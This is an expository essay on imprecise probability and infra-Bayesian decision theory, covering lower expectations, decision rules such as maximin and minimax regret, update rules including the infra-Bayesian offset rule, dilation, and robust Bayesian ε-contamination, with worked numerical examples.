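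Walley used a similar example to argue that lower expectations are a better general language than lower probabilities. A person judges that a football team is no more likely to win than not, at least as likely to win as to draw, and at least as likely to draw as to lose. The resulting credal set has three corners. If we keep only the lower and upper probabilities of the three outcomes, the set gains two more corners, and the lower expectation of a bet on a win minus a bet on a draw falls from 0 to −1/6. If the person then learns that the team didn't lose, the lower probability of a win is 1/2 under the original judgements but only 2/5 under the bounds.

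Lower expectations avoid the loss because, by the envelope theorem, they determine the whole credal set. They don't always require more numbers, either. The single condition L(1_a − 1_b) ≥ 0 describes K exactly, while all six lower probabilities together do not. Walley thought lower probabilities had received so much attention out of habit, because in ordinary probability the probabilities of events determine every expectation. With the more general lower expectations, however, sorting no longer works and we have to go back to linear programming. Walley preferred sets of acceptable gambles, which are more general still and can also settle some questions about events of probability zero. Infra-Bayesian theory uses lower expectations rather than these sets, but since it defines them on gambles from the start, it can express comparative judgements.

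### Sets of outcomes

The simplest belief function puts all its mass on one event C. The person knows that the outcome is in C and nothing else, so

L(f) = min over ω in C of f(ω).

Denœux calls such a belief function logical, and de Cooman and colleagues call L the vacuous lower prevision relative to C. In the original infra-Bayesian posts, it is a sharp infradistribution if C is compact, and its minimal points are all the probability distributions supported on C. The name is easy to misread because philosophers often call a single precise probability "sharp". A sharp infradistribution is a single probability only if C contains one outcome. If C is all of Ω, it is vacuous.

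The earlier hypothesis that every other bit in an infinite string is 0 is sharp, with C the set of strings that have zeros in the even positions. C doesn't have to be convex, since it is a set of outcomes, not distributions.

With finitely many outcomes, the formula for L(f) in terms of masses shows that every belief function is a mixture of sharp infradistributions. Ellsberg's urn, for example, is a mixture with a 1/3 chance of {red} and a 2/3 chance of {black, yellow}. Kosoy and Appel proved that a sharp infradistribution can't be a mixture of two different crisp ones, and they suspected that others have this property too.

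The set K is one of them. Suppose K were a mixture of two credal sets. Both would have to contain the distribution that makes c certain, because K contains it and only copies of it can mix to produce it. If one set also contained a distribution that made b more probable than a, mixing that distribution with certainty of c from the other set would produce a distribution in K that still made b more probable than a, which is impossible. Both sets therefore lie inside K. A corner of K can't be a mixture of other members of K, so both sets contain all three corners and equal K. A comparative judgement can therefore be as basic as a set of outcomes, even though no belief function can express it.

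## Choosing an action when probabilities are imprecise

With a single distribution, we can rank all options by expected value, but with a credal set, the best option can differ from one distribution to another. Statisticians and economists have proposed several rules for choosing in this case. Some rank every option, while others only eliminate the bad ones and may leave several to choose from.

### Six rules and a chance of rain

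Suppose that rain has a probability p between 0.2 and 0.6. Option A pays 10 if it rains, B pays 10 if it doesn't, and C pays 4.5 for certain. Their expected values are 10p, 10(1 − p) and 4.5, so A is worth between 2 and 6, and B between 4 and 8. In this table, f is the option under consideration and K is the credal set:

| Rule | Options it allows | Choice here |
|---|---|---|
| maximin | highest L(f) | C |
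| Hurwicz's rule | highest αL(f) + (1 − α)U(f), for a fixed α from 0 to 1 | B if α < 7/8, C if α > 7/8 |
| minimax regret | smallest maximum regret over K | B |
| E-admissibility | highest E_p(f) for at least one p in K | A or B |
| maximality | no option g has L(g − f) > 0 | A, B or C |
| interval dominance | no option g has L(g) > U(f) | A, B or C |

Maximin compares the lower expectations 2, 4 and 4.5. Statisticians call it Γ-maximin, where Γ is the credal set, because plain "maximin" can also mean comparing the worst payoffs. The two rules agree when the credal set is vacuous.

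The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted average of the worst and best cases, with weight α on the worst. B is then worth 8 − 4α, so the rule chooses C only if α is greater than 7/8. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) points out that Hurwicz was mainly interested in the whole family of rules that depend only on the best and worst cases. The weights could, for example, change with the gap between the two cases.

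The regret of an option under p is the best expected value available under p minus the option's own. (A later section covers the regret of a learning agent, a related quantity that builds up over time.) The largest regrets are 8 − 2 = 6 for A, at p = 0.2, 6 − 4 = 2 for B, at p = 0.6, and 8 − 4.5 = 3.5 for C, at p = 0.2. Minimizing the largest regret therefore selects B. But adding an option can change the result, even if the new option isn't selected. Suppose a fourth option is worth 20 if it rains and −10 if it doesn't, so its expected value is −4 at p = 0.2 and 8 at p = 0.6. Its largest regret is 12, so it isn't selected, but it raises B's largest regret to 4 and leaves C's at 3.5, which switches the choice from B to C.

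E-admissibility, which Levi advocated, rejects C because C is not best under any p. For C to be best, 10p and 10(1 − p) would both have to be at most 4.5, but they add up to 10. Walley's preferred rule, maximality, rejects an option only if a single alternative is better under every member of K. It keeps C because A is worse than C at p = 0.2 and B is worse than C at p = 0.6.

Interval dominance is more lenient than maximality because it compares the worst case for one option with the best case for another, even if these occur under different distributions. Suppose a new option yields 11 if it stays dry and −5 if it rains, so its expected value is 11 − 16p. B is better for every p above 1/6, so maximality rejects the new option. Interval dominance keeps it because its upper expectation is 7.8 and no other option's lower expectation exceeds 7.8.

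*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) proves that every E-admissible option is maximal and every maximal option survives interval dominance. Maximin choices are always maximal but, as with C, need not be E-admissible. With n options, interval dominance requires computing 2n lower and upper expectations, while maximality requires n² − n, so interval dominance is a useful quick first filter.

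If a rule leaves several options, the agent has to choose among them some other way, and making each choice separately can mean missing a sure gain, as with Wheeler's two contracts. The philosopher Adam Elga argued that no rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he later acknowledged in an erratum that at least one does.

### Tossing a coin between A and B

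Suppose the person may also toss a fair coin and take A on heads and B on tails. They then have a 1/2 chance of winning 10 whether or not it rains, so the coin toss has an expected value of 5 under every p. It always beats C, so maximin, maximality and E-admissibility now all reject C. Troffaes gives a similar example, in which a random choice between two options is worth 2.4 for certain and beats a sure 2.35 that had been the maximin choice.

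Allowing randomisation makes the set of available gambles convex, so maximality and E-admissibility coincide. The maximin choice is then also best under some member of K. Here that member is p = 0.5, under which A, B and the coin toss all have expected value 5.

Infra-Bayesian papers nonetheless usually model policies as deterministic. The value of 5 depends on the coin being independent of whatever determines the chance of rain. If an adversary could see the coin first, it could set p = 0.2 after heads and p = 0.6 after tails. The coin toss would then be worth only 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, less than C. Treating a policy as randomized means assuming that nothing in the environment can read or influence the random choice. This may be false for a program whose random number generator is weak or whose opponent can inspect its code.

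Kosoy and Appel therefore treat the generator as part of the environment. The agent requests a random result as an action and receives it as an observation, and each hypothesis describes how reliable the generator is. If a hypothesis includes a fair, independent coin, the deterministic policy "toss it, then take A on heads and B on tails" is worth 5, so the agent loses nothing.

Infra-Bayesianism also has a technical reason for excluding random choice. Some of its problems involve a predictor that knows the agent's policy. It represents these by giving the agent infinite reward if it ever acts against the prediction, so that the worst case is a correct prediction. An agent that chose at random would have some chance of contradicting any definite prediction, so its expected reward would be infinite whatever the prediction was, and the method would fail.

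### Axioms for maximin

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, derived maximin from conditions on preferences. Economists usually cite the version published in 1989. Its options are acts, which give a lottery over outcomes in each possible state of the world. Mixing two acts means mixing their lotteries state by state. The axioms are:

1. Weak order: the person can compare any two acts, and the preferences are transitive.
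2. Certainty independence (weaker than in expected utility theory): f is better than g exactly when a mixture of f with a constant act is better than the same mixture of g with it.
3. Continuity: if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse.
4. Monotonicity: if f gives at least as good a lottery as g in every state, f is at least as good as g.
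5. Uncertainty aversion (an addition to the usual axioms): if f and g are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as f.
6. Non-degeneracy: the person is not indifferent between all acts.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences satisfy the first five axioms exactly when they can be represented by maximin expected utility, with some utility function and some closed convex set of finitely additive probabilities. If the preferences also satisfy non-degeneracy, the set is unique.

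The rain example shows why they weakened independence. Maximin prefers C, worth 4.5, to B, worth 4. If we mix each equally with A, the mixture of C and A is worth 3.25 in the worst case, while the mixture of B and A is worth 5. The preference reverses because A and B hedge each other. The usual independence axiom forbids this reversal. Certainty independence allows it because it applies only to mixtures with constant acts, which can't hedge anything. For example, mixing each equally with a sure payoff of 1 gives 2.75 for C and 2.5 for B, so maximin still prefers C.

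Uncertainty aversion makes hedging desirable. If A paid 2 more whatever the weather, its lower expectation would be 4, the same as B's, but an equal mixture of the two would pay a certain 6. Expected utility maximisers also satisfy the axiom, but they never prefer a mixture of two equally good acts to either act alone.

In the proof, certainty independence implies the rules for scaling a gamble and adding a constant, and uncertainty aversion then implies superadditivity. The set of probabilities comes from a separating hyperplane argument like the one for the envelope theorem. With these axioms, we can therefore derive a coherent lower expectation from choices instead of prices.

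Infradistributions that aren't crisp violate certainty independence. Under the earlier example h(f) = min(f(0), f(1)/2 + 1/2), the gamble (1, 0) and a sure 0.5 are equally good, but mixing each equally with a payoff of 0 lowers only the value of the sure amount. Without certainty independence, an agent can prefer to bet a moderate amount. With a crisp infradistribution and linear utility, an agent offered an even-odds bet of any size on one outcome can always do best by staking everything or nothing. Kosoy gives a non-crisp example, h(f) = min(3f(0), f(1)), in which an agent with half a dollar does best by betting a quarter on outcome 1. It then has 0.25 dollars under outcome 0 and 0.75 under outcome 1, which gives a value of min(3 × 0.25, 0.75) = 0.75.

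The set in the theorem describes a person's choices, and it need not contain every distribution that the evidence allows. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* connects two kinds of preference that use the same set. An objective preference for one option over another holds only when the first is at least as good under every prior in the set, while subjective preferences follow maximin. In the rain example, no objective preference holds between any two of A, B and C, so maximin is used to rank them. Maximin is cautious in that it selects a sure amount over an uncertain option unless the uncertain option is at least as good under every prior.

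### Objections to maximin

This caution can look absurd. Suppose a bet pays 100 unless one particular ticket out of a million is drawn, in which case it pays nothing. An agent using maximin with a vacuous credal set would take a sure 1 over this bet. One reply is that the vacuous set includes a distribution under which the losing ticket is certain to be drawn. On this view, anyone who finds the agent's choice absurd probably knows something that rules that distribution out, and so has a reason to use a smaller set.

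Critics of infra-Bayesianism have similarly asked why a maximin agent wouldn't spend its life preparing for a stroke or a meteor. Kosoy and Appel answer that the agent considers the worst case only within each hypothesis, and then averages across hypotheses using its prior. Suppose one hypothesis, with probability 0.05, allows a meteor to destroy everything whatever the agent does. It adds the same amount to the value of every option, so it doesn't affect the choice. If a precaution would help under that hypothesis but do harm under the other, which has probability 0.95, the agent takes it only if the gain is more than 19 times the loss. I think this answers the objection for an agent with a sensible prior, but much of the limit on caution that critics wanted from a less pessimistic rule then comes from the prior.

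Another objection is that maximin can lead someone to refuse free information. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White that shows how. You know nothing about whether a statement X is true. Someone who does know takes a fair coin, writes whichever of X and "not X" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side, then hides which side is heads. If the coin lands with X showing, it has landed heads exactly if X is true, so your probability of heads widens from 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. The same happens if "not X" is showing.

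Suppose a ticket costs 0.4 and pays 1 on heads. Before looking at the coin, a maximin agent buys the ticket for an expected gain of 0.1. After looking, the agent declines it, because the lower expectation is −0.4 whichever statement is showing. An agent who foresaw this would pay almost 0.1 to avoid looking. I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected value for an agent with a single distribution. Looking does harm here because the maximin agent works out a new worst case after the observation. The plan "buy the ticket whatever I see" is still worth 0.1, and the infra-Bayesian update rule is designed to preserve such plans, as the next section explains.

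Maximin is also sensitive to distributions at the edge of the set. The choice between B and C depends only on whether the highest probability of rain exceeds 0.55. Someone who is confident that the probability of rain is at most 0.5, but unwilling to exclude 0.6, must either treat the higher values like any others or leave them out. Offsets provide a compromise. If each p above 0.5 has an offset of 10(p − 0.5), then B is worth 10 − 10p + 10p − 5 = 5 for all of these values, and B beats C. The higher probabilities then affect only the options that do much worse under them. But the person has to justify the offsets, which evidence rarely determines exactly.

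### Guarantees and reductions to maximin

Kosoy uses maximin mainly because it provides guarantees. If the true distribution is in K, then the true expected value of f is at least L(f), so maximin picks the option with the highest guaranteed expected value. Under suitable conditions, a learning agent can eventually secure the guaranteed value of whichever hypothesis is true. An upper expectation provides no such guarantee, since B could be worth 8 but could also be worth 4.

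Kosoy has also asked which decision rules allow an agent to learn. Maximin and Hurwicz's rule allow learning for some natural classes of hypotheses, but adding two maximin criteria with different rewards fails in general. Kosoy left open whether any other rules work, apart from optimistic rules under which enlarging the credal set never lowers its value.

Some other rules turn out to be maximin with a different set. For Hurwicz's rule with weight α on the worst case, find the best option f* and the member p* of K under which f* does best. Then replace K with

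K′ = αK + (1 − α)p*.

Every maximin choice for K′ is a Hurwicz choice for K, because the lower expectation of any option f over K′ is αL(f) + (1 − α)E_{p*}(f), which can't exceed the Hurwicz value of f and equals it for f*. In the rain example with α = 1/2, the best option is B and p* = 0.2, so K′ is the interval from 0.2 to 0.4. The lower expectations of A, B and C over K′ are 2, 6 and 4.5, so B is the maximin choice.

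This doesn't make the two rules interchangeable, because K′ depends on the payoffs and we had to solve the Hurwicz problem to find it. Kosoy argues that the change is often harmless for an agent whose prior favours simple hypotheses, because the new prior also favours them if the utility function is simple and α isn't too small.

Minimax regret can also be recast using offsets, if hypotheses may depend on the utility function. Let V(p) be the best expected value available under p, and give each p the offset 8 − V(p), where 8 is the largest value of V in the rain example. The worst-case values are then 2 for A, 6 for B and 4.5 for C, each equal to 8 minus the option's largest regret. Adding an option can change V, and therefore the offsets, so the rule still depends on the menu.

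Kosoy and Appel have a more general theorem for objectives of the form

maximise over policies π the minimum over environments e of V(e, x),

where x is the expected utility of π in e, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The function V, which is separate from the V(p) above, specifies how much the designer cares about achieving x in each environment. It must increase with x, its slope in x must stay above some positive number, and its second derivative must be bounded above. Some single causal law then ranks all policies in the same order by maximin, for every utility function.

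If V is concave in x, the construction applies the duality from earlier to its tangent lines. For example, V = (3x − x²)/2 is the minimum of the lines (1.5 − s)x + s²/2 for s between 0 and 1, which give a-measures with mass 1.5 − s and offset s²/2. If V isn't concave, the proof first rescales all the values by an increasing function that makes it concave. This preserves the order of the policies but not the sizes of the gaps between their values. The theorem covers only objectives that already involve a worst case over environments, so it gives no reason to prefer maximin to an average. A designer who wants different levels of performance in different environments can use the theorem to express that objective as a single infra-Bayesian hypothesis.

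## Updating on an observation

When an agent with a single distribution p learns that an event A has happened, it applies Bayes' rule. It gives probability 0 to the outcomes outside A and divides the other probabilities by p(A). Several rules extend this to a credal set, and after the same observation, one can make an outcome certain while another makes it unlikely.

### Conditioning every distribution

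The standard method applies Bayes' rule to each member of the credal set K. The new lower expectation of a gamble f is

L(f | A) = min over p in K of E_p(1_A f) / p(A).

Suppose someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, and announces that the ball isn't yellow. If black had probability b before the announcement, red now has probability (1/3)/(1/3 + b). This is 1 when b = 0 and 1/3 when b = 2/3, so the probability of red now lies between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black lies between 0 and 2/3.

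Walley derived the same method from prices. Consider a deal to buy f for μ that lapses, with the money returned, if A doesn't happen. Its payoff is 1_A(f − μ), and L(f | A) is the price μ that solves

L(1_A(f − μ)) = 0.

This is the generalised Bayes rule. The deal's expected value under p is p(A)(E_p(f | A) − μ). If every member of K gives A a positive probability, the smallest of these values is 0 exactly when μ is the smallest conditional expectation. For a bet on red with μ = 1/3, the deal pays 2/3 on red, −1/3 on black and 0 on yellow. Its expected value is 2/9 − b/3, which reaches its minimum of 0 at b = 2/3.

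The equation has more than one solution when A has a lower probability of zero. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) discusses an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman. A great boxer fights a great wrestler, and someone tosses a fair coin. A witness who saw both the toss and the fight says only that they "matched", meaning heads and a win for the boxer, or tails and a win for the wrestler. Since we know nothing about how the toss and the fight are related, K includes distributions under which they never match. Under those distributions the deal is worth 0 at any price, so every μ ≤ 0 solves the equation for a bet on heads.

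The usual remedy is to discard the members of K that gave A probability 0 and condition the rest, which amounts to taking the largest solution. But a member that gave A a probability of one in a billion stays in the set and counts as much as any other. Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, admits that this can look extreme but replies that a cautious person would not reject a distribution without being sure it is wrong.

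### Dilation

Let X be a fair coin and Y a second coin, tossed independently, whose probability q of heads is completely unknown. Someone tosses both and tells us only whether they match. They both land heads with probability q/2 and both land tails with probability (1 − q)/2, so a match has probability 1/2 whatever q is, and the problem of zero probabilities doesn't arise. By Bayes' rule, the probability that X landed heads is

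(q/2)/(1/2) = q after a match, and 1 − q after a mismatch.

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of heads for X widens from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1, whichever report we hear. This widening is called dilation. Gong and Meng's formal definition requires that, for every possible observation, the new interval for an event strictly contain the old one.

White, whose painted coin in the last section has the same structure, took dilation as a sign that imprecise probability is a defective theory of belief. The argument uses Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, on which our present beliefs should match the ones we expect to have in the future. If we know that our probability for X will soon be the whole interval from 0 to 1, it should be the whole interval now. But X is a fair coin, and 1/2 is the only probability here that we have good grounds for.

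On the other reading, the wide interval is correct. Someone sure that Y would land heads would take a match as proof that X landed heads, and someone sure that Y would land tails would take it as proof that X landed tails. The report is irrelevant to X only if q = 1/2, and we have no reason to assume that. Each member of the credal set also obeys the reflection principle, because its future probability that X landed heads is equally likely to be q or 1 − q, which average 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the two new belief states are different even though their intervals are the same. The member with q = 0.9 gives X a 0.9 probability of heads after a match and 0.1 after a mismatch, a difference that the intervals alone don't show.

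I find the second reading convincing as an account of belief, but it doesn't justify the choices that follow from it. The maximin agent in the last section refused a good bet on a fair coin after either observation. Here it would do the same, because its worst case is q = 0 after a match and q = 1 after a mismatch, although no coin has both biases.

### A plan that conditioning abandons

An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan it judged best beforehand still looks best after each observation. Diffractor and Vanessa show how conditioning violates dynamic consistency, using two environments in which an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, the agent gets a reward of 1 for naming the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads"; if the coin lands tails, it gets 0.5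 whatever it says. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in.

When the coin shows tails, saying "tails" helps in COPY and costs nothing in REVERSE HEADS, so the agent plans to do that. The expected rewards then depend on what it says when the coin shows heads:

| Answer after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

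For example, 0.75 is an even chance of 0.5 and 1. The maximin plan is to say "tails" every time.

Suppose the coin lands heads. This had probability 1/2 in both environments, so conditioning keeps them both and deletes what would have happened after tails. Saying "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 for both answers, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. It would say "heads" for a tiny bonus, and an agent that behaves like this is guaranteed only about 0.25 instead of 0.5.

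### Carrying offsets through the update

Conditioning has discarded the rewards that the two environments would have paid after tails. These contributed 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the expected reward in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Kosoy and Appel keep these amounts as offsets. After heads, each environment becomes an a-measure with mass 1/2 on heads:

| Answer after heads | COPY: half the reward + 0.5 | REVERSE HEADS: half the reward + 0.25 | Worst case |
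|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |

These are the values from before the toss, so the agent still prefers to say "tails".

For the general rule, let h be an infradistribution, and let g give the payoffs of the agent's plan outside A. Write [f, g] for the gamble that pays f if A happens and g if it doesn't. The updated value of f is

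h(f | A, g) = (h[f, g] − h[0, g]) / (h[1, g] − h[0, g]).

The subtraction and division are the normalisation from earlier. Call the denominator P. In terms of a-measures (m, b), the update works like this:

1. Delete the part of m that lies outside A.
2. Add to b the value that the deleted part gave to g.
3. Subtract h[0, g] from every offset, then divide all masses and offsets by P.

In the example, h[0, g] = min(0.5, 0.25) = 0.25 and h[1, g] = min(1, 0.75) = 0.75, so P = 0.5. After normalising, COPY has mass 1 and offset 0.5, and REVERSE HEADS has mass 1 and offset 0. Saying "tails" is now worth min(0.5, 1) = 0.5 and saying "heads" is worth min(1.5, 0) = 0, and normalising has changed the scale of the values but not their order.

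Dynamic consistency follows by rearranging the formula:

h[f, g] = h[0, g] + P · h(f | A, g).

As long as P is positive, one continuation beats another after the observation exactly when the whole plan containing it was better beforehand.

If h is the expectation under a single distribution p, then h[f, g] = E_p(1_A f) + E_p(1_{not A} g). The second term cancels in both the numerator and the denominator, leaving E_p(1_A f)/p(A), which is Bayes' rule. A Bayesian can therefore ignore g. With a minimum over several distributions, the terms don't separate, because g affects which distribution attains the minimum.

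The number P serves as the probability of the observation. For a credal set, it lies between the lower and upper probabilities of A. It equals the lower probability if g is 0 everywhere and the upper probability if g is 1 everywhere. If P = 0, normalisation fails and the update is undefined. When the agent has a prior over several hypotheses, each hypothesis's new weight is proportional to its old weight times its P, as in Bayes' rule. The formula also covers uncertain evidence with a continuous likelihood function ℓ, if we replace [f, g] with ℓf + (1 − ℓ)g.

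Scaling the masses without adding offsets would be worse than ordinary conditioning. In another of Diffractor and Vanessa's examples, one distribution gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01. Conditioning ignores this difference. If we only scale, a later payoff x is worth 0.5x under the first distribution and 0.01x under the second, so the second will nearly always be the worst case, even though it predicted the observation badly. If the agent would have received 1 had the observation not occurred, the offsets are 0.5 and 0.99. The second distribution then gives values between 0.99 and 1, and it can only be the worst case if the expected later payoff under the first is above 0.98.

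The blog post *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* does a similar calculation, with two guesses about where someone left a phone, but reaches a different conclusion. It finds that with g = 1, the guess that predicted the evidence badly gains mass, and it warns that such updates are extremely sensitive to outliers. The post seems to treat the offset as extra probability. An offset is value the agent counts as already secured, so a larger offset makes a hypothesis matter less when the agent takes the minimum over hypotheses. The warning does apply to g = 0, where the guess that predicted badly dominates.

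### The rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1993

Economists had this rule long before 2020. In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993), Gilboa and Schmeidler defined preferences after an event A in terms of preferences before it. One act is better than another given A if it was already better when both were given the same payoffs g outside A. They write h for g, so the literature calls this an h-Bayesian update. The rearranged formula above shows that the infra-Bayesian rule ranks acts in exactly this way. Kosoy has since said that the correct update rule was already in the 1993 paper, though without a-measures or nonlinear expectations, and that the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism is combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory.

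The two theories choose g differently. Pires recounts that Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured making g the best possible prize, so that the agent treats the occurrence of A as a disappointment. When both a capacity and a set of distributions can represent the preferences, the agent keeps only the distributions that gave A its highest probability and conditions those on A. This coincides with Dempster's rule for belief functions. Augustin and Schollmeyer describe a compromise that keeps every p for which p(A) is at least α times the upper probability of A. Setting α = 0 gives the generalised Bayes rule, and α = 1 gives Dempster's.

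For gambles with payoffs between 0 and 1, several older rules are the infra-Bayesian formula with different choices of g. The last column shows what they make of the announcement that the ball from Ellsberg's urn isn't yellow:

| Payoff assumed if A doesn't happen | Rule | Probability of red |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | geometric rule | 1 |
| 1 | Dempster's rule | 1/3 |
| the conditional price μ itself | generalised Bayes rule | 1/3 to 1 |
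| whatever the agent's plan pays | infra-Bayesian rule | depends on the plan |

The first two are easy to check with the urn's masses, which are 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {black, yellow}. The geometric rule keeps only the masses of events entirely inside A, which leaves {red}. Dempster's rule cuts each event down to the part inside A, so the mass of 2/3 moves to {black}. In the third row, μ solves L[f, μ] = μ, which is the generalised Bayes equation with μ added to both sides. Pires uses this condition as an axiom: if f is as good as a sure μ once A has happened, then [f, μ] should be as good as a sure μ beforehand. Together with Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for maximin, it implies that the agent conditions every distribution, provided they all give A positive probability.

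Fixing g in advance guarantees consistency only for plans that yield g outside A. In the coin example, g = 1 gives both environments an offset of 0.5, and the two answers tie again.

Gong and Meng use an old puzzle to show that Dempster's rule can even produce a sure loss. Three prisoners know that one of them, chosen at random, will receive parole and the others will die. The first asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard truthfully names the second. If the first prisoner is the lucky one, the guard could have named either, and names the second with some unknown probability δ. The first prisoner's chance of survival is therefore

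(δ/3)/(δ/3 + 1/3) = δ/(1 + δ),

which lies between 0 and 1/2. Dempster's rule gives 1/2, as if δ were 1. If the guard had named the third prisoner, the rule would also have given 1/2, as if δ were 0. Someone who follows it would sell a bet on the first prisoner's survival for 0.4 beforehand, when its probability is 1/3, and buy it back for 0.45 after either answer. After each answer, the rule assumes that the other answer would have paid the best prize, and no single plan fits both assumptions.

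### Beliefs that depend on what did not happen

The infra-Bayesian rule avoids this by taking g from the agent's actual plan, but then the agent's beliefs after an observation depend on payoffs it can no longer receive. Suppose the agent will hear whether the ball from Ellsberg's urn is yellow and, if it isn't, will choose between betting on red and betting on black. As with Ellsberg's original bets, the maximin plan is to bet on red if yellow pays 0 and on black if yellow pays 1.

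Once the agent hears "not yellow", the remaining choice is the same in both problems. The generalised Bayes rule favours red in both and Dempster's rule favours black in both, so an agent using either rule abandons one of its plans. An agent using the infra-Bayesian rule carries out both plans, because the rule gives red a probability of 1 in the first problem and 1/3 in the second, even though the evidence about the ball is the same.

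Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, use a similar urn to show that no update rule can avoid the conflict. Anyone who obeys consequentialism, the principle that choices should depend only on what can still happen, must choose the same colour in both problems and so can't carry out both of Ellsberg's plans. Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism too, but they keep ordinary credal sets without offsets. Their rules condition only some members of the set, chosen so that the original plan remains best. In Ellsberg's urn, these would have b ≤ 1/3 if yellow pays 0 and b ≥ 1/3 if yellow pays 1. The member with b = 1/3 would work in both problems, but they show that adding a third option can remove any such overlap. The dependence on unrealised payoffs therefore comes from dynamic consistency and occurs even in a theory without offsets.

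One can instead allow that agents may care about when they learn something, as Gul and Pesendorfer (2018) do in *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*. They keep consequentialism and evaluate gambles by working backwards from the end. Credal sets built step by step also avoid the conflict, as the section on planning explains, but the urn's credal set is not built that way for this announcement.

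Hanany and Klibanoff cite the economist Mark Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen in favour of letting possibilities that did not occur still affect an agent's choices. If an agent values a payoff partly for how it hedges other payoffs, as a maximin agent does, it has no obvious reason to stop doing so when one of the possibilities fails to occur. An agent that does stop needs some way to bind itself to its plans, or it loses the guarantee it chose them for.

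An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates the loss. A driver finds a hitchhiker stranded in the desert and offers a lift, but only to someone who will pay on reaching the city. The driver predicts this with 99% accuracy. Let death be worth 0, survival after paying 0.4 and survival without paying 0.5. A hitchhiker who conditions on having arrived compares 0.4 with 0.5 and refuses to pay. The driver will probably predict this refusal and leave the hitchhiker to die. An infra-Bayesian hitchhiker weights each value by the probability of reaching the city under that policy, instead of rescaling the two policies separately. The comparison is then between 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 and 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the hitchhiker pays.

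One objection to this way of updating is that it no longer separates beliefs from desires. Two agents with the same credal set and the same evidence can end up with different beliefs because they wanted different things, so neither can simply adopt the other's conclusions. The agent also has to keep track of what it would have done in situations that never arose. In the coin example, suppose the agent would have mistakenly said "heads" after tails. The offsets would then be 0 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS, and the best answer after heads would be "heads", with a worst case of 0.25, compared with 0 for "tails". The agent's answer after heads therefore depends on a mistake it would have made only if the coin had landed tails.

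An agent could avoid updating by choosing a complete policy at the start and following it. The infra-Bayesian rule gives the same behaviour while letting the agent work out the details as it goes. Kosoy doubts that the update rule was necessary for infra-Bayesian guarantees and thinks good learning algorithms matter more in practice.

I think this drawback is acceptable for a maximin agent that has to act on its updated beliefs, because it would otherwise abandon plans it had good reason to make, but not for someone who only wants to know what to conclude from the evidence. After "not yellow", the generalised Bayes interval from 1/3 to 1 is a correct report about the urn. The infra-Bayesian probability of 1 serves to keep the agent committed to a bet on red and is not a forecast that the ball is red.

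## Learning from data with many priors

The generalised Bayes rule is also a method of statistical inference. In robust Bayesian analysis, a statistician uses a class of priors instead of a single one, updates each prior and reports the range of answers. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) gives the usual reason, which comes from the statistician James Berger: nobody can state a prior exactly, especially in a finite amount of time.

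Suppose someone gives a hypothesis H a prior probability between 0.45 and 0.55, and then sees evidence that is four times as probable if H is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on H by 4. Odds of 0.45/0.55 become 3.27, which is a probability of 0.77, and odds of 0.55/0.45 become 4.89, or 0.83. If the likelihood ratio were 100 instead of 4, the posterior probability would be between 0.988 and 0.992, so disagreements about the prior within the original range would hardly matter.

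Martin (2022), in *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics*, distinguishes two ways of using the range. A robust Bayesian wants to use a single posterior and uses the range to check it, while a follower of Walley takes the whole set of posteriors as the answer.

### Contaminating a prior

A popular class starts from a prior π that the statistician roughly believes, and mixes in a small amount of anything else:

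{ (1 − ε)π + εq : q is any distribution }.

This is ε-contamination. If π(H) = 1/2 and ε = 0.1, the prior probability of H ranges from 0.45 to 0.55, as in the example.

The posterior bounds have a closed form. Let ℓ(θ) be the probability of the data under hypothesis θ, let I be the average of ℓ under π, and let I(A) be the part of that average that comes from a set of hypotheses A. As Martin shows,

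lower probability of A = (1 − ε)I(A) / [(1 − ε)I + ε · max of ℓ outside A],

upper probability of A = [(1 − ε)I(A) + ε · max of ℓ in A] / [(1 − ε)I + ε · max of ℓ in A].

The lower bound comes from putting all the contamination on the best-fitting hypothesis outside A, and the upper bound comes from putting it all on the best-fitting hypothesis inside A. In the example, ℓ can be 4 for H and 1 for its negation, since only the ratio matters. The bounds are then 1.8/2.35 ≈ 0.77 and 2.2/2.65 ≈ 0.83.

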